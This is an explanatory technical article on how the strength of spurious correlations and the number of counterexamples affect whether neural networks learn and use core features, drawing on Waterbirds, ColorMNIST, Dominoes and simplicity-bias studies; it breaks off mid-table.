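# How the strength of a spurious correlation and the size of minority groups affect what networks learn of core features

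## What is varied, and what is measured, in these experiments?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that predicts the right answer but is not part of what makes it right. Neural networks readily learn such patterns. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks that were trained to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals. Such a network scores well on new data that resemble its training set but fails where the pattern does not hold.

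The failure occurs either because the network never learned the property that matters or because it learned the property but gave it too little weight in the final decision. Both causes produce the same wrong answers but need different remedies. If the network has learned the property, correcting its last layer is enough and takes little compute. Otherwise, it needs new training on better data. To tell the two causes apart, researchers build training sets in which they control how often the misleading pattern holds, train a network on each, and then test separately which properties the network uses and which its internal representation contains.

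### Waterbirds and its four groups

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that much of this research relies on. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a new background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network must classify the bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The bird is the *core feature*, the property of the input that determines the label. The background is the *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background.

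Two types of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, with these numbers of training images:

| | Land background | Water background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

(Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four numbers in an order that would make waterbirds on water the largest group. That looks like a slip. Sagawa and colleagues give 56 as the number of waterbirds on land, and Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tabulate all four as above.)

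The *majority groups* are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, with 4,555 training images in all. The *minority groups* are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, with 240 images, or 5% of the total. Each minority image is a *counterexample*, a training example whose background is typical of the other type of bird. Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, because a test set with the training proportions would have too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them reliably.

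### Correlation strength, minority share and minority count

The *correlation strength*, p, is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The *minority share*, q = 1 − p, is the share in which it disagrees, and the *minority count*, m, is the number of such examples, or q times the size of the training set. Waterbirds has p = 0.95, q = 0.05 and m = 240.

Papers often report p as a percentage and call it the correlation, which invites a misreading, since 95% here is a rate of agreement. To get a correlation coefficient, code the label and the spurious feature as +1 or −1. If both values are equally common, each variable has mean zero and variance one, and the coefficient is simply the average of their product. The product is +1 in a share p of the examples and −1 in the rest, so

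r = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A p of 0.95 therefore corresponds to a correlation coefficient of 0.90, and a p of 0.5 to no correlation. The classes in Waterbirds are not balanced (77% of its training images show landbirds), and its four group sizes give a slightly lower coefficient of about 0.87.

The value of p that means no correlation also depends on the number of classes. ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, has five classes and five colours. A colour chosen at random agrees with the class a fifth of the time, so p = 0.2 when there is no correlation. A single p describes some datasets poorly. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the spurious feature. 94% of the blond faces are female, but the dark-haired faces divide almost evenly between men and women. Over the whole dataset, gender agrees with hair colour only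 about 55% of the time.

Most experiments raise p while holding the size of the training set fixed, or nearly so, and this changes q and m together. With 10,000 images:

| p | q | m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In a training set of 10,000 images, raising p from 0.95 to 0.995 barely changes the size of the majority groups, from 9,500 images to 9,950, but it cuts the counterexamples from 500 to 50. Their share and their number both fall by 90%, so if the network does worse, the results don't show which fall was responsible. Separating the two requires changing the size of the training set as well. For example, 100,000 images at p = 0.995 contain 500 counterexamples, as many as 10,000 images at p = 0.95. Comparisons between datasets can mislead for the same reason. Blond men, the smallest group in CelebA, make up a smaller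 share of the training set than waterbirds on land do in Waterbirds (0.9% against 1.2%), but there are 1,387 images of them and only 56 of waterbirds on land.

How an experimenter sets p matters a little too. To reach p = 1 on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues discarded the minority groups, which also shrank the training set by 5%. To reach p = 0.5, they replaced the background in as few images as possible.

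### Worst-group accuracy: what the network uses

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of Waterbirds images right, if the test images came in the training proportions, but it would get every counterexample wrong. Because average accuracy hides this failure, researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, by *ordinary training*, which minimises the average loss over the training set with no correction for groups. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

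The same network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. But it had not learned a rule from these counterexamples that generalized to new ones, so only accuracy on held-out images is informative here.

With two classes, a network that guessed at random would score about 50% in every group. A worst-group accuracy near zero is therefore a sign that the network follows the spurious feature even when it points to the wrong class. Such a score does not show whether the network has also encoded the core feature but given it too little weight to change the prediction.

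Removing the spurious feature from test images can be a misleading way to test whether a network has learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on the Dominoes datasets, whose images stack two pictures. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1 and serves as the spurious feature. The bottom half, which is harder to classify and determines the label, shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. They blacked out the top half, but a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network that uses only the top half may classify a blacked-out top half as a 1 and still ignore the bottom. This is a good reason to examine the network's internal representations instead.

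### Decoded accuracy: what the representation contains

In an image classifier of this kind, a long stack of layers turns the image x into a list of numbers e(x), called the representation, and a single linear layer turns the representation into a prediction. *Decoded accuracy* is the worst-group accuracy after refitting only that last layer on data in which the spurious feature does not help predict the label. Kirichenko and colleagues used the following version of the procedure on the benchmark datasets.

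1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the skewed training set, then freeze it. Nothing in e changes from here on.
2. Discard the last layer. Run held-out images through the rest and record e(x), the last-layer inputs, for each. Rescale every number in the list to mean zero and standard deviation one.
3. Make the held-out data group-balanced: keep the whole of the smallest group and draw equally many examples at random from each of the others. The Waterbirds validation set has 467, 466, 133 and 133 images in its four groups, so a balanced subset has 4 × 133 = 532.
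4. Fit a logistic regression to predict the label from e(x). This is a linear classifier that puts the probability of "waterbird" at σ(w·e(x) + b), where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fit chooses the weights w and the offset b to minimise the prediction loss plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. Repeat with ten different balanced subsets and average the weights.
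5. Test the frozen network with its new last layer on each group separately, and report the lowest accuracy.

The balancing in step 3 is the main reason this procedure measures what e(x) encodes about the bird. In balanced data half of the waterbirds are on land, so the background does not help to predict the bird, and putting weight on it does not improve the regression's fit. If the refitted classifier does well on every group, the information it uses must come from the bird, and that information was already in e(x) before the refitting.

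Kirichenko and colleagues proposed the procedure, which they called Deep Feature Reweighting, mainly as a repair. Izmailov and colleagues used it mainly to compare representations, and they also refit the last layer to predict the spurious feature instead. *Complexity Matters* (2024) uses the same approach to track the learning of the core and spurious features separately during training.

### Three states and two yardsticks

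Whether a decoded accuracy of 85% is good depends on what the same kind of network achieves when trained without a spurious correlation, and on what a network that never learned the core feature would score. We can use these two baselines to define three states.

The core feature is *present but unused* when decoded accuracy is near that of a model trained without the spurious correlation, but worst-group accuracy before refitting is poor. It is *degraded* when decoded accuracy is clearly below that model's but still above the baseline for features not learned from the core signal. It is *absent* when decoded accuracy is no better than that baseline.

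The upper benchmark is measured in more than one way. On ColorMNIST, Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same small network on digits whose colours had no relation to their class, and its worst-group accuracy was 94.5%, varying by about a point between runs. On Dominoes they used what they call optimal accuracy, which is the accuracy of a model trained and tested on images with the top half blacked out. The two methods gave different results on Waterbirds, where a model trained at p = 0.5 reached 91.9% on ordinary test images, while one trained and tested on birds against plain grey reached 95.5%, presumably because there was no background to interfere. Decoded accuracy is measured on images with backgrounds, so 91.9% is the fairer comparison.

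Chance, which is 50% with two classes, is far too lenient as the lower yardstick, because features that a network learned for some other purpose often happen to separate the classes. Kirichenko and colleagues measured this on Dominoes. They trained a network on the top halves alone, so that it learned its features without seeing a coat or a truck, and then refitted its last layer on balanced images with both halves. The resulting "transfer accuracy" was 92.5% when the bottom half was a digit, 92.1% when it was clothing and 61.4% when it was a car or a truck. A decoded accuracy of 92% on the clothing task is therefore no evidence that the network learned anything about clothes, but 80% on cars and trucks would be good evidence that it learned about those.

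Waterbirds has a similar problem. Researchers usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and such a network already has features that distinguish birds. With only its last layer refitted and its features not trained on Waterbirds, it reached 88.7%, about three points below the uncorrelated model's 91.9%. This small gap leaves very little room to detect a degraded feature. Calling a feature "absent" would also mean only that training on Waterbirds had added nothing to the pretrained features, not that the network cannot represent birds.

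### A low score can mean faint as well as missing

The last layer is refitted on limited data, so how well it recovers the core feature depends on the number of examples. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) makes this dependence explicit by evaluating a representation's quality with a classifier trained on a stated number of examples. In the Waterbirds case, a balanced subset has only 532 images, while the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 inputs.

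An idealised calculation gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose that each of d inputs varies at random with standard deviation one, and that the average waterbird and the average landbird lie a distance Δ apart. With unlimited data, the best linear classifier gets a share Φ(Δ/2) of the images right, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now estimate the two averages from k balanced examples and classify each new image by whichever average is nearer. Every one of the d inputs contributes some estimation error, and accuracy drops to roughly

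Φ( Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 4d/k)) ).

With d = 2,048 and k = 532, accuracy on a strongly encoded feature (Δ = 3) falls from an attainable 93% to 82%. Accuracy on a fainter one (Δ = 2) falls from 84% to 68%, and getting back to 84% takes about a hundred times as many balanced examples. The logistic regression in step 4 should do better than this when only a few inputs carry the feature, and Kirichenko and colleagues chose its penalty because their balanced sets were small relative to the number of inputs. But a small balanced set still understates fainter features more.

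Whether a core feature counts as "absent" therefore depends on the amount of balanced data, the use of a linear classifier, and the choice of the last layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes non-linear classifiers that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences from language models more accurately than comparable linear ones did. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by using features from all layers, arguing that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. A high decoded accuracy is good evidence that the core feature is present, provided it is well above the lower yardstick, but a low accuracy is weaker evidence that the feature is absent.

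## How does the core feature fare as the correlation rises from weak to nearly perfect?

On ColorMNIST, networks largely stop using the core feature well before their representations lose it. The dataset has five classes of coloured digits, each containing a pair of digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and assigned its own colour. Kirichenko and colleagues gave a share p of each class's training digits the class colour and spread the other four colours evenly over the rest. At each p, they trained a small convolutional network for five epochs (passes through the data) and measured its worst-group accuracy. They then refitted the last layer on randomly coloured digits to measure decoded accuracy.

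| p | Counterexamples | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Decoded accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 (no correlation) | 43,200 | 94.5 ± 1.0 | – |
| 0.8 | 10,800 | 85.1 ± 2.2 | 93.8 ± 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 5,400 | 66.0 ± 7.2 | 92.6 ± 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 2,700 | 40.8 ± 3.6 | 91.6 ± 0.8 |
| 0.995 | 270 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 80.4 ± 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 77.3 ± 1.3 |

(The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs. The counterexample counts assume 54,000 training images, which is what remains of MNIST's 60,000 after a tenth goes to validation.)

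As p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, worst-group accuracy drops by 44 points and decoded accuracy by 2. At p = 0.95 the network misclassifies most digits in its worst group, yet a new last layer trained on the same frozen features gets at least 91.6% right in every group, about three points below a network trained without the correlation. Over this range, the features still encode the digit, but the network uses it less and less. The variation between runs is consistent with this. At p = 0.9 the standard deviation is 7.2 points for worst-group accuracy and only 0.7 for decoded accuracy, so networks that encode the digits about equally well differ a great deal in how heavily their last layers weight them.

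Above p = 0.95 the representation itself gets worse. Decoded accuracy falls by 11 points between p = 0.95 and p = 0.995, and by another 3 when the last counterexamples are removed. The step from 0.95 to 0.995 removes nine tenths of the counterexamples, but accuracy also falls faster for each halving of their number. Halving them by going from 0.8 to 0.9, or from 0.9 to 0.95, lowers accuracy by about one point. The step to 0.995 is equivalent to 3.3 halvings, and accuracy falls by 3.4 points per halving. At the earlier rate, decoded accuracy at p = 0.995 would have been about 88%.

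This table doesn't establish a threshold, because Kirichenko and colleagues measured nothing between 0.95 and 0.995. The figures fit a smooth bend as well as a sudden drop at, say, 0.98. Five epochs is also very little training. At p = 0.995, the 270 counterexamples provide only 13 or 14 images for each of the twenty wrong pairings of class and colour, and the network sees each image five times. More training might have improved the representation. On the two-part Dominoes images, they trained a larger network for 500 epochs, and its decoded accuracy still almost matched the optimum at p = 0.99.

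The baselines are also inadequate here. The upper baseline, 94.5%, is the ordinary accuracy of the network trained without the correlation. Its last layer learned from the whole training set, whereas the refitted layers learned from a much smaller validation set. That difference alone may explain some of the small shortfall at p = 0.8 to 0.95. There is no lower baseline, because Kirichenko and colleagues did not refit the last layer of an untrained network or of one trained only to recognise colours. We therefore can't tell whether the network that scored 77.3% at p = 1 learned the core feature poorly or not at all.

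Results on Waterbirds, with networks pretrained on ImageNet, match the flat part of the table. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.95 cut worst-group accuracy from 91.9% to 73.8%, but on birds against plain grey it fell only from 94.7% to 93.7%. A background can also be a core feature that goes unused. When Kirichenko and colleagues also swapped the roles, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the misleading cue, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.2% to 77.4%, but on backgrounds without birds it hardly changed (93.6% to 93.1%).

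### What the representation encodes about digit and colour

The ColorMNIST design came from Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, who measured how much a similar network's last hidden layer encoded about the digit and how much about the colour. They ran test images, coloured at random, through the trained network and fitted a logistic regression that predicts the class y from each representation z. They then computed

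Î(Y;Z) = (1/n) Σ_z Σ_y p(y|z) log[ p(y|z) / p(y) ],

where p(y|z) is the regression's probability for class y, p(y) is the share of images in that class, and n is the number of images. This is an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about y. It is zero if the regression can only output the class frequencies for every image. With five equally common classes and natural logarithms, it reaches log 5, or about 1.6, if the regression is certain about every image. A second regression gives the corresponding figure for colour.

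As p rose, the estimated information about the digit fell and the information about colour rose. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the networks after each epoch, worst-group accuracy was much lower where the representation encoded a lot about colour, especially where it encoded more about colour than about the digit. This was true even when the information about the digit was high. Like the table above, but with a different measure, these results show that what a representation contains can differ from what the network uses. On Waterbirds, ordinary training also produced representations with a lot of information about the bird, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.6%.

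Decoded accuracy is a better measure than this estimate for judging how much of the digit is lost. The estimate uses the true classes only to fit the regression. After that, the sum measures how confident the regression is, so a confident wrong answer adds as much as a confident right one. But the estimate also shows something that accuracy doesn't, which is that colour takes up more of the representation as the digit takes up less.

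At p = 0.995, ordinary training in this study gave a worst-group accuracy of 0.0% and an average accuracy of 20.1%. A network that used only colour would score 20% on randomly coloured digits, so at this strength the predictions seem not to depend on the digit at all. Kirichenko and colleagues could still decode the digit from a similar network with 80.4% accuracy.

At p = 0.995, methods built to make a network rely on the digit did no better than a new last layer fitted to features from ordinary training. A method that uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group reached 78.5% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and their own method reached 80.6% with the same labels. The comparison is rough, because the refitted layer had extra balanced data and the training details differed. Still, it suggests that much of the 14-point shortfall from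 the uncorrelated network comes from having so few counterexamples, and that any training method would have trouble recovering it.

Their other measurement, which they call alignment loss, is the average distance between the representations of two training images that have the same class but different colours. It also rose with p, so digits of one class moved apart according to colour. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every class,

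worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B·C₁·(alignment loss) + C₂·√(8 log(G/δ)/n_g).

Here B bounds the size of the last layer's weights, C₁ bounds how fast the loss can change with its input, C₂ is the largest value the loss can take, G is the number of groups in the class and n_g is the size of its smallest group. If images of one class lie close together whatever their colour, the network cannot do much worse on any one colour than it does on average. The bound does not guarantee the converse, and it becomes uninformative at high p. With 48,000 training images at p = 0.995, each mismatched pairing of class and colour has about 12 images. For δ = 0.05 and G = 5, the last term alone is about 1.75 times C₂, which is larger than the gap can be. At the strongest correlations, the evidence linking alignment to accuracy therefore comes from the experiments.

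*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) uses artificial representations with a target feature and a nuisance feature to show that a decoding classifier can itself learn a spurious correlation when its training data is unbalanced. As the share of training examples in which the two features agreed rose from half to 90%, a measure of how strongly the classifier's output reacted to a change in the nuisance alone rose from about 0 to about 0.75. Balanced data removed this effect when the two features lay along unrelated directions. When the directions overlapped, the classifier still reacted to the nuisance after balanced training, but its accuracy in decoding the target changed by at most 0.03 for the standard methods. The simulation had a deliberately weak signal and does not model a real network, but it means that the digit and colour directions could have moved closer together between p = 0.8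 and p = 0.95 even though the decoded accuracies stayed flat.

### Comparison with an untrained network

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, supplied the baseline that the ColorMNIST sweep lacks by decoding features from networks before training as well as after. They called a feature enhanced if training made it easier to decode and suppressed if it became harder. Each of their Trifeature images shows one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They used the image networks AlexNet and ResNet-50, and fitted linear decoders on images in which the three features were independent.

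All three features could already be decoded from the untrained networks. Colour was the easiest, followed by shape and then texture, and colour could be decoded perfectly from AlexNet's final convolutional layer. When the networks were trained to classify one feature and the others were unrelated to the label, training made the target feature easier to decode, unless decoding was already at ceiling. It suppressed the other features, though they stayed above chance, so a feature that can be decoded well above chance after training may still have been easier to decode before it.

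In Hermann and Lampinen's main sweep, one feature determined the label and a second, spurious feature matched the label in a fraction p of the images. They varied p from 0.1 (no correlation, since each feature had ten possible values) to 0.9. Each training set had 4,900 images, so even at p = 0.9 about 490 were counterexamples. Training enhanced the core feature at every value of p. They had expected the spurious feature to become easier to decode as it predicted the label better. Instead, it stayed about as suppressed as it was with no correlation until p = 0.9, where it rose slightly above its untrained level.

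Up to p = 0.9, ordinary training on these images increased what the network encoded about the core feature. But the sweep didn't test any values between 0.9 and 1.0, the range in which decoding on ColorMNIST fell most.

At p = 1 both features predict the label perfectly, so nothing in the training data distinguishes the core feature from the spurious one. When shape and colour both predicted the label, colour was nearly perfectly decodable from AlexNet, while shape was harder to decode in two layers than before training. When shape and texture both predicted it, shape was much easier to decode than texture, and texture was harder to decode in the final convolutional layer than before training. The rankings were the same in ResNet-50. In each pair, the feature that was easier to decode before training was also easier to decode afterward. So if the core feature is the harder one to decode,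 training on perfectly correlated data can leave the network encoding less of it than before.

### A hard feature can fade while the easy one is still less reliable

Hermann and Lampinen's other sweep gave a much worse result for the core feature. They trained a small fully connected network on 256 strings of 32 ones and zeros. The first 16 digits contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can read. The other 16 contained a hard one, the parity of two digits (whether exactly one of them is a 1), which no linear layer can compute. The hard feature serves as the core feature here, although it matched the label in only 90% of the examples. The researchers varied p, the rate at which the easy feature matched the label, from 0.5 to 1.

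At low p the network relied on the hard feature. As p rose, it shifted to the easy one too early. At p = 0.8 it already relied more on the easy feature, even though the hard feature was more accurate.

The two features are wrong independently, so at p = 0.8 they disagree in 26% of examples (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). When they disagree, the hard feature is right in 18 cases out of 26, or 69%. The best rule therefore always follows the hard feature and is right 90% of the time, and using the easy feature as well does not improve on that. Following the easy feature alone gives 80%. The training set contains only limited evidence for the better rule. Out of 256 examples, about 46 have the hard feature right and the easy one wrong, and about 20 have the reverse.

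The decoding results differ sharply from those on ColorMNIST. Hermann and Lampinen could decode the hard feature reliably only from networks that were using it. To check whether the information was stored in a form that a linear decoder misses, they fitted small non-linear decoders on 2,048 examples, but these recovered little more. Individual input digits could still be decoded with about 80% accuracy even when they were irrelevant, but the combination computed from them disappeared. In this task there seems to be no wide range of p in which the core feature is present but unused, because its use and its decodability decline together.

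Kirichenko and colleagues first describe their findings as contrary to these and later, more accurately, as adding to them. The parity feature could not be decoded above chance before training, so there is no reason to expect it in a network whose training never required it. The shapes and textures could be partly decoded from the start, and the digits probably could too. The easy feature in the bit strings could already be decoded with about 75% accuracy before training. At p = 0.65 the network learned this feature first and parity later. That order fits the gradient explanation, in which examples the network already classifies correctly using an easy cue contribute little to further learning.

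Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it. The parity is hard to learn from 256 examples when a tenth of the parities are misleading, regardless of p, and a larger sample might have kept it decodable at higher p. Hermann and Lampinen also fitted straight lines to five runs at each setting. These lines show the direction of the change but would hide any threshold.

### Weak correlations and rare patterns

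A spurious correlation can raise accuracy when p is low. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small convolutional network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In a chosen share b of the training images, they placed squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. Position also matches shape by chance in a third of the remaining images, so p = b + (1 − b)/3. On test images with no link between shape and position, the network did better with b between 0.1 and 0.5 (p between 0.4 and about 0.67) than when trained without the bias. At high b, its accuracy approached chance.

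They suggest that the extra signal may help optimisation, but they did not test this conjecture. At p = 0.6 they also compared the representations of 1,000 test images with one another. The representations of squares resembled one another, as did those of ovals, while hearts were less distinct. The representations also contained faint traces of position, which were missing from the network trained without the bias. So the network had started to encode the shortcut at a correlation too weak to visibly harm its predictions.

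A network can learn to rely on a spurious pattern from very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to between one and several thousand training images of a single class, in three standard datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. To measure reliance, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong random noise over the whole image, three examples were enough to increase this count markedly in all six combinations of dataset and class they tried. Small, localised patterns generally had less effect.

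The pattern and the class are almost uncorrelated over the whole dataset. If a share a of the images carry the pattern, all of them in a class that makes up a share π of the data, the correlation coefficient is roughly √(a(1 − π)/π), which is 0.02 for three images out of 60,000 and a class of one tenth. But every image with the pattern belongs to the class, so the experiment is at the weak end when measured by overall correlation and at the extreme strong end when measured by agreement among those images. A low overall correlation gives little protection against a network learning the pattern if the few images that carry it all belong to one class.

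Judging by accuracy, these rare patterns did almost no damage to the core feature. On unaltered test images, accuracy stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST across all the networks, and between 87.6% and 89.3% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. This is expected, since nearly all the training images lacked the pattern and the network had to learn the objects to classify them. When the patterns were added to test images of other classes, some of the strongest lowered accuracy even in networks that had never seen them, so only the additional fall reflects learning. That additional fall began at around 10 to 100 patterned training examples. (Yang and colleagues put this at 0.001% to 0.01% of the training data, but 10 to 100 images in 60,000 is about 0.02% to 0.2%.)

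Yang and colleagues repeated the test with natural scenes such as autumn, grass or dim light. They removed every training image with a given scene, then put back a few that showed it with one class of object. In five of nine trials, ten such images significantly increased the number of other objects that a pretrained ResNet-50 assigned to that class. In a simplified linear model, they also found that the effect of the pattern jumps as soon as its share of the data rises above zero, provided the pattern is strong compared with the noise around it. This jump in learning the spurious feature does not imply an equally sudden loss of the core feature, which was hardly harmed in these experiments.

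### Larger and more recent networks

These sweeps all date from 2020 to 2024, mostly used small or artificial inputs, and tested no network larger than a ResNet-50. We found no sweep from 2025 or 2026 that tracks how well the core feature can be decoded from a larger network, so the pattern on ColorMNIST is best treated as an early finding about small networks.

The closest recent work, *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), compared three ways of fine-tuning large language models at two levels of spurious correlation, 10% and 90%. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions from a document. Performance often fell at the higher level, but not always, and no fine-tuning method was best throughout. The paper reports the models' performance, so a fall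 at 90% does not show whether the model still encodes the core feature or fine-tuning has degraded it. The experiments also did not go above 90%, where most of the damage to the representation on ColorMNIST occurred.

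## What remains of the core feature when there are no counterexamples at all?

At p = 1, the labels no longer identify which feature they refer to. If the 240 counterexamples are removed from Waterbirds, "waterbird or landbird?" has the same answer as "water or land?" for each of the remaining 4,555 images, so a network that has learned only to recognise backgrounds classifies them all correctly. A single image of a duck in a forest would be enough to distinguish the two questions. This is why *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (2022), which studies how networks can choose the images that people should label next, calls images with mismatched backgrounds disambiguating.

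A perfect correlation also removes most of what training could gain from the core feature. A network that uses only the background cannot bring its average loss below

−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q),

however well it chooses its probabilities. This floor is 0.20 at q = 0.05 and 0.056 at q = 0.01. To get below it, the network has to learn something about the birds or memorise individual images. At q = 0 the floor is zero, so the background alone can bring the loss as close to zero as we like.

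Even with no counterexamples, using the core feature can lower a network's loss, because a network that uses both features can separate the two classes by a wider margin than a network that uses only one. In experiments from 2020, however, a large network trained at p = 1 did not end up using both features, contrary to what we would expect from this reasoning.

### Outputs that do not depend on the harder feature

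Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features each determine the label perfectly but differ in complexity. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly using that feature alone. A "linear" feature needs one piece, because one class lies above zero and the other below. A "5-slab" feature, in which the two classes alternate over five intervals, needs four. Their image dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, places a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a 1 above a photograph of a truck.

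Shuffling a feature across test examples shows whether a trained network relied on it. Each example receives a value of that feature drawn at random, whatever its label, and keeps everything else. On the synthetic data, shuffling the simplest feature reduced the networks' ability to rank positive examples above negative ones to chance. Shuffling all the other features together had no effect, even with 249 slab features and only one linear feature. On MNIST-CIFAR, four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone, and shuffling the photographs left the distribution of their output scores essentially unchanged. The networks ignored the photographs even though they could be learned, since one of the four networks classified 95.4% of them correctly when trained on them alone.

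Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, summarise this result as showing that networks learn "only the simplest" features. The shuffling test does not establish this, because swapping a car for a truck might change the representation only in directions that have zero weight in the last layer. The output score would then not change, but a new last layer could still distinguish the car from the truck.

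Kirichenko and colleagues replied that, on stacked images, Shah and colleagues had tested only p = 1 and had looked only at the networks' predictions. Both observations are correct, but the reply does not cover two other results in the 2020 paper.

Shah and colleagues tested an easy, linear feature that was right only 95% of the time. They gave a tenth of the examples a value of this feature close to zero and unrelated to the label, so that half of these fell on the wrong side. The slab features remained perfect, and networks trained on them alone reached 100% accuracy. With both kinds available, fully connected networks of six sizes all reached only about 95% on test data, and shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to 50%. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had fitted most of the counterexamples individually without finding the rule behind them. This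 experiment, which again measures only which features networks use, shows that they can rely completely on the easier feature even when its correlation with the label is imperfect.

The other is a theorem about the hidden layer, which comes closer to a claim about content. The theorem assumes data in which the first input is +1 or −1 and gives the label. The second input also gives the label but is harder to use, since it is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other. The remaining d − 2 inputs are noise. The network has one hidden layer of k units, each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Shah and colleagues proved that after a few steps of training, with high probability, each unit's weight on the first input is close to 2/√k in size, while its weight on the second is at most of order 1/(√(dk)·log d). The second weight is smaller by a factor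 of roughly √d and has barely changed from its random starting value.

When d is large, refitting the last layer of such a network would not recover the harder feature. The first input almost always determines which units are active. With the first input held fixed, every active unit is a linear function of the second input, and so is any weighted sum of the units. A linear function cannot put 0 on one side of a threshold and both −1 and +1 on the other, so at best the refitted layer gets one class and half of the other right. Its worst-group accuracy is then 50%, no better than guessing. Similarly, a linear decoder could not recover the parity of two digits in the bit-string experiment.

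*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a related task, where the core feature is whether exactly one of two inputs is on and the spurious feature is linear. In a two-layer network, the spurious feature competes with the core feature during training and eventually suppresses it. The paper proves that the spurious feature always dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible.

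The theory gives reason to expect real loss of the core feature at p = 1, at least in small networks that would have to build it from scratch. The 2020 experiments could not show whether the same happens in image networks, because nobody had decoded those networks' representations.

### Decoding the lower half of stacked images

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on the three Dominoes datasets. The core feature is another digit (MNIST-MNIST), a piece of clothing (MNIST-Fashion) or a vehicle (MNIST-CIFAR), shown below the spurious 0 or 1. They made versions of each dataset at p = 0.95, 0.99 and 1, and trained a ResNet-20, a fairly small image network, on each for 500 epochs. Training started from random weights, so the network could not have learned the core feature beforehand. They then refit the last layer on a held-out fifth of the training data, in which all four groups were equally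 common.

At p = 1, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. The networks classified by the top digit every time, as Shah and colleagues had found. But decoded accuracy was high when the bottom half showed a digit or clothing, and low only for cars and trucks.

At p = 0.99 and p = 0.95, decoded accuracy almost matched the optimum on all three datasets, including the one with cars and trucks. Those photographs come from CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images of each class. If each photograph appears once and a fifth are set aside, p = 0.99 leaves about 80 counterexamples. With that many, the network learned to represent cars and trucks nearly as well as it could have without a digit on top, which it failed to do when there were no counterexamples.

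From these results, Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the core feature can be decoded with high accuracy if p is below 1, or if the gap in complexity between the core and spurious features is smaller than that between a photograph and a digit. This is accurate about decoding, but high decoding accuracy does not always mean that the network learned the core feature, as a control experiment in the paper's appendix shows for clothing at p = 1.

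### What a network can decode without having learned it

The control is the transfer accuracy introduced earlier as a lower yardstick, from a network that learned its features from the top digits alone. Here it is next to the decoded accuracy of the networks trained on whole images at p = 1:

| Bottom half | Transfer accuracy (%) | Decoded accuracy at p = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 or 9 | 92.5 | 99% |
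| Coat or dress | 92.1 | comparable to transfer |
| Car or truck | 61.4 | comparable to transfer |

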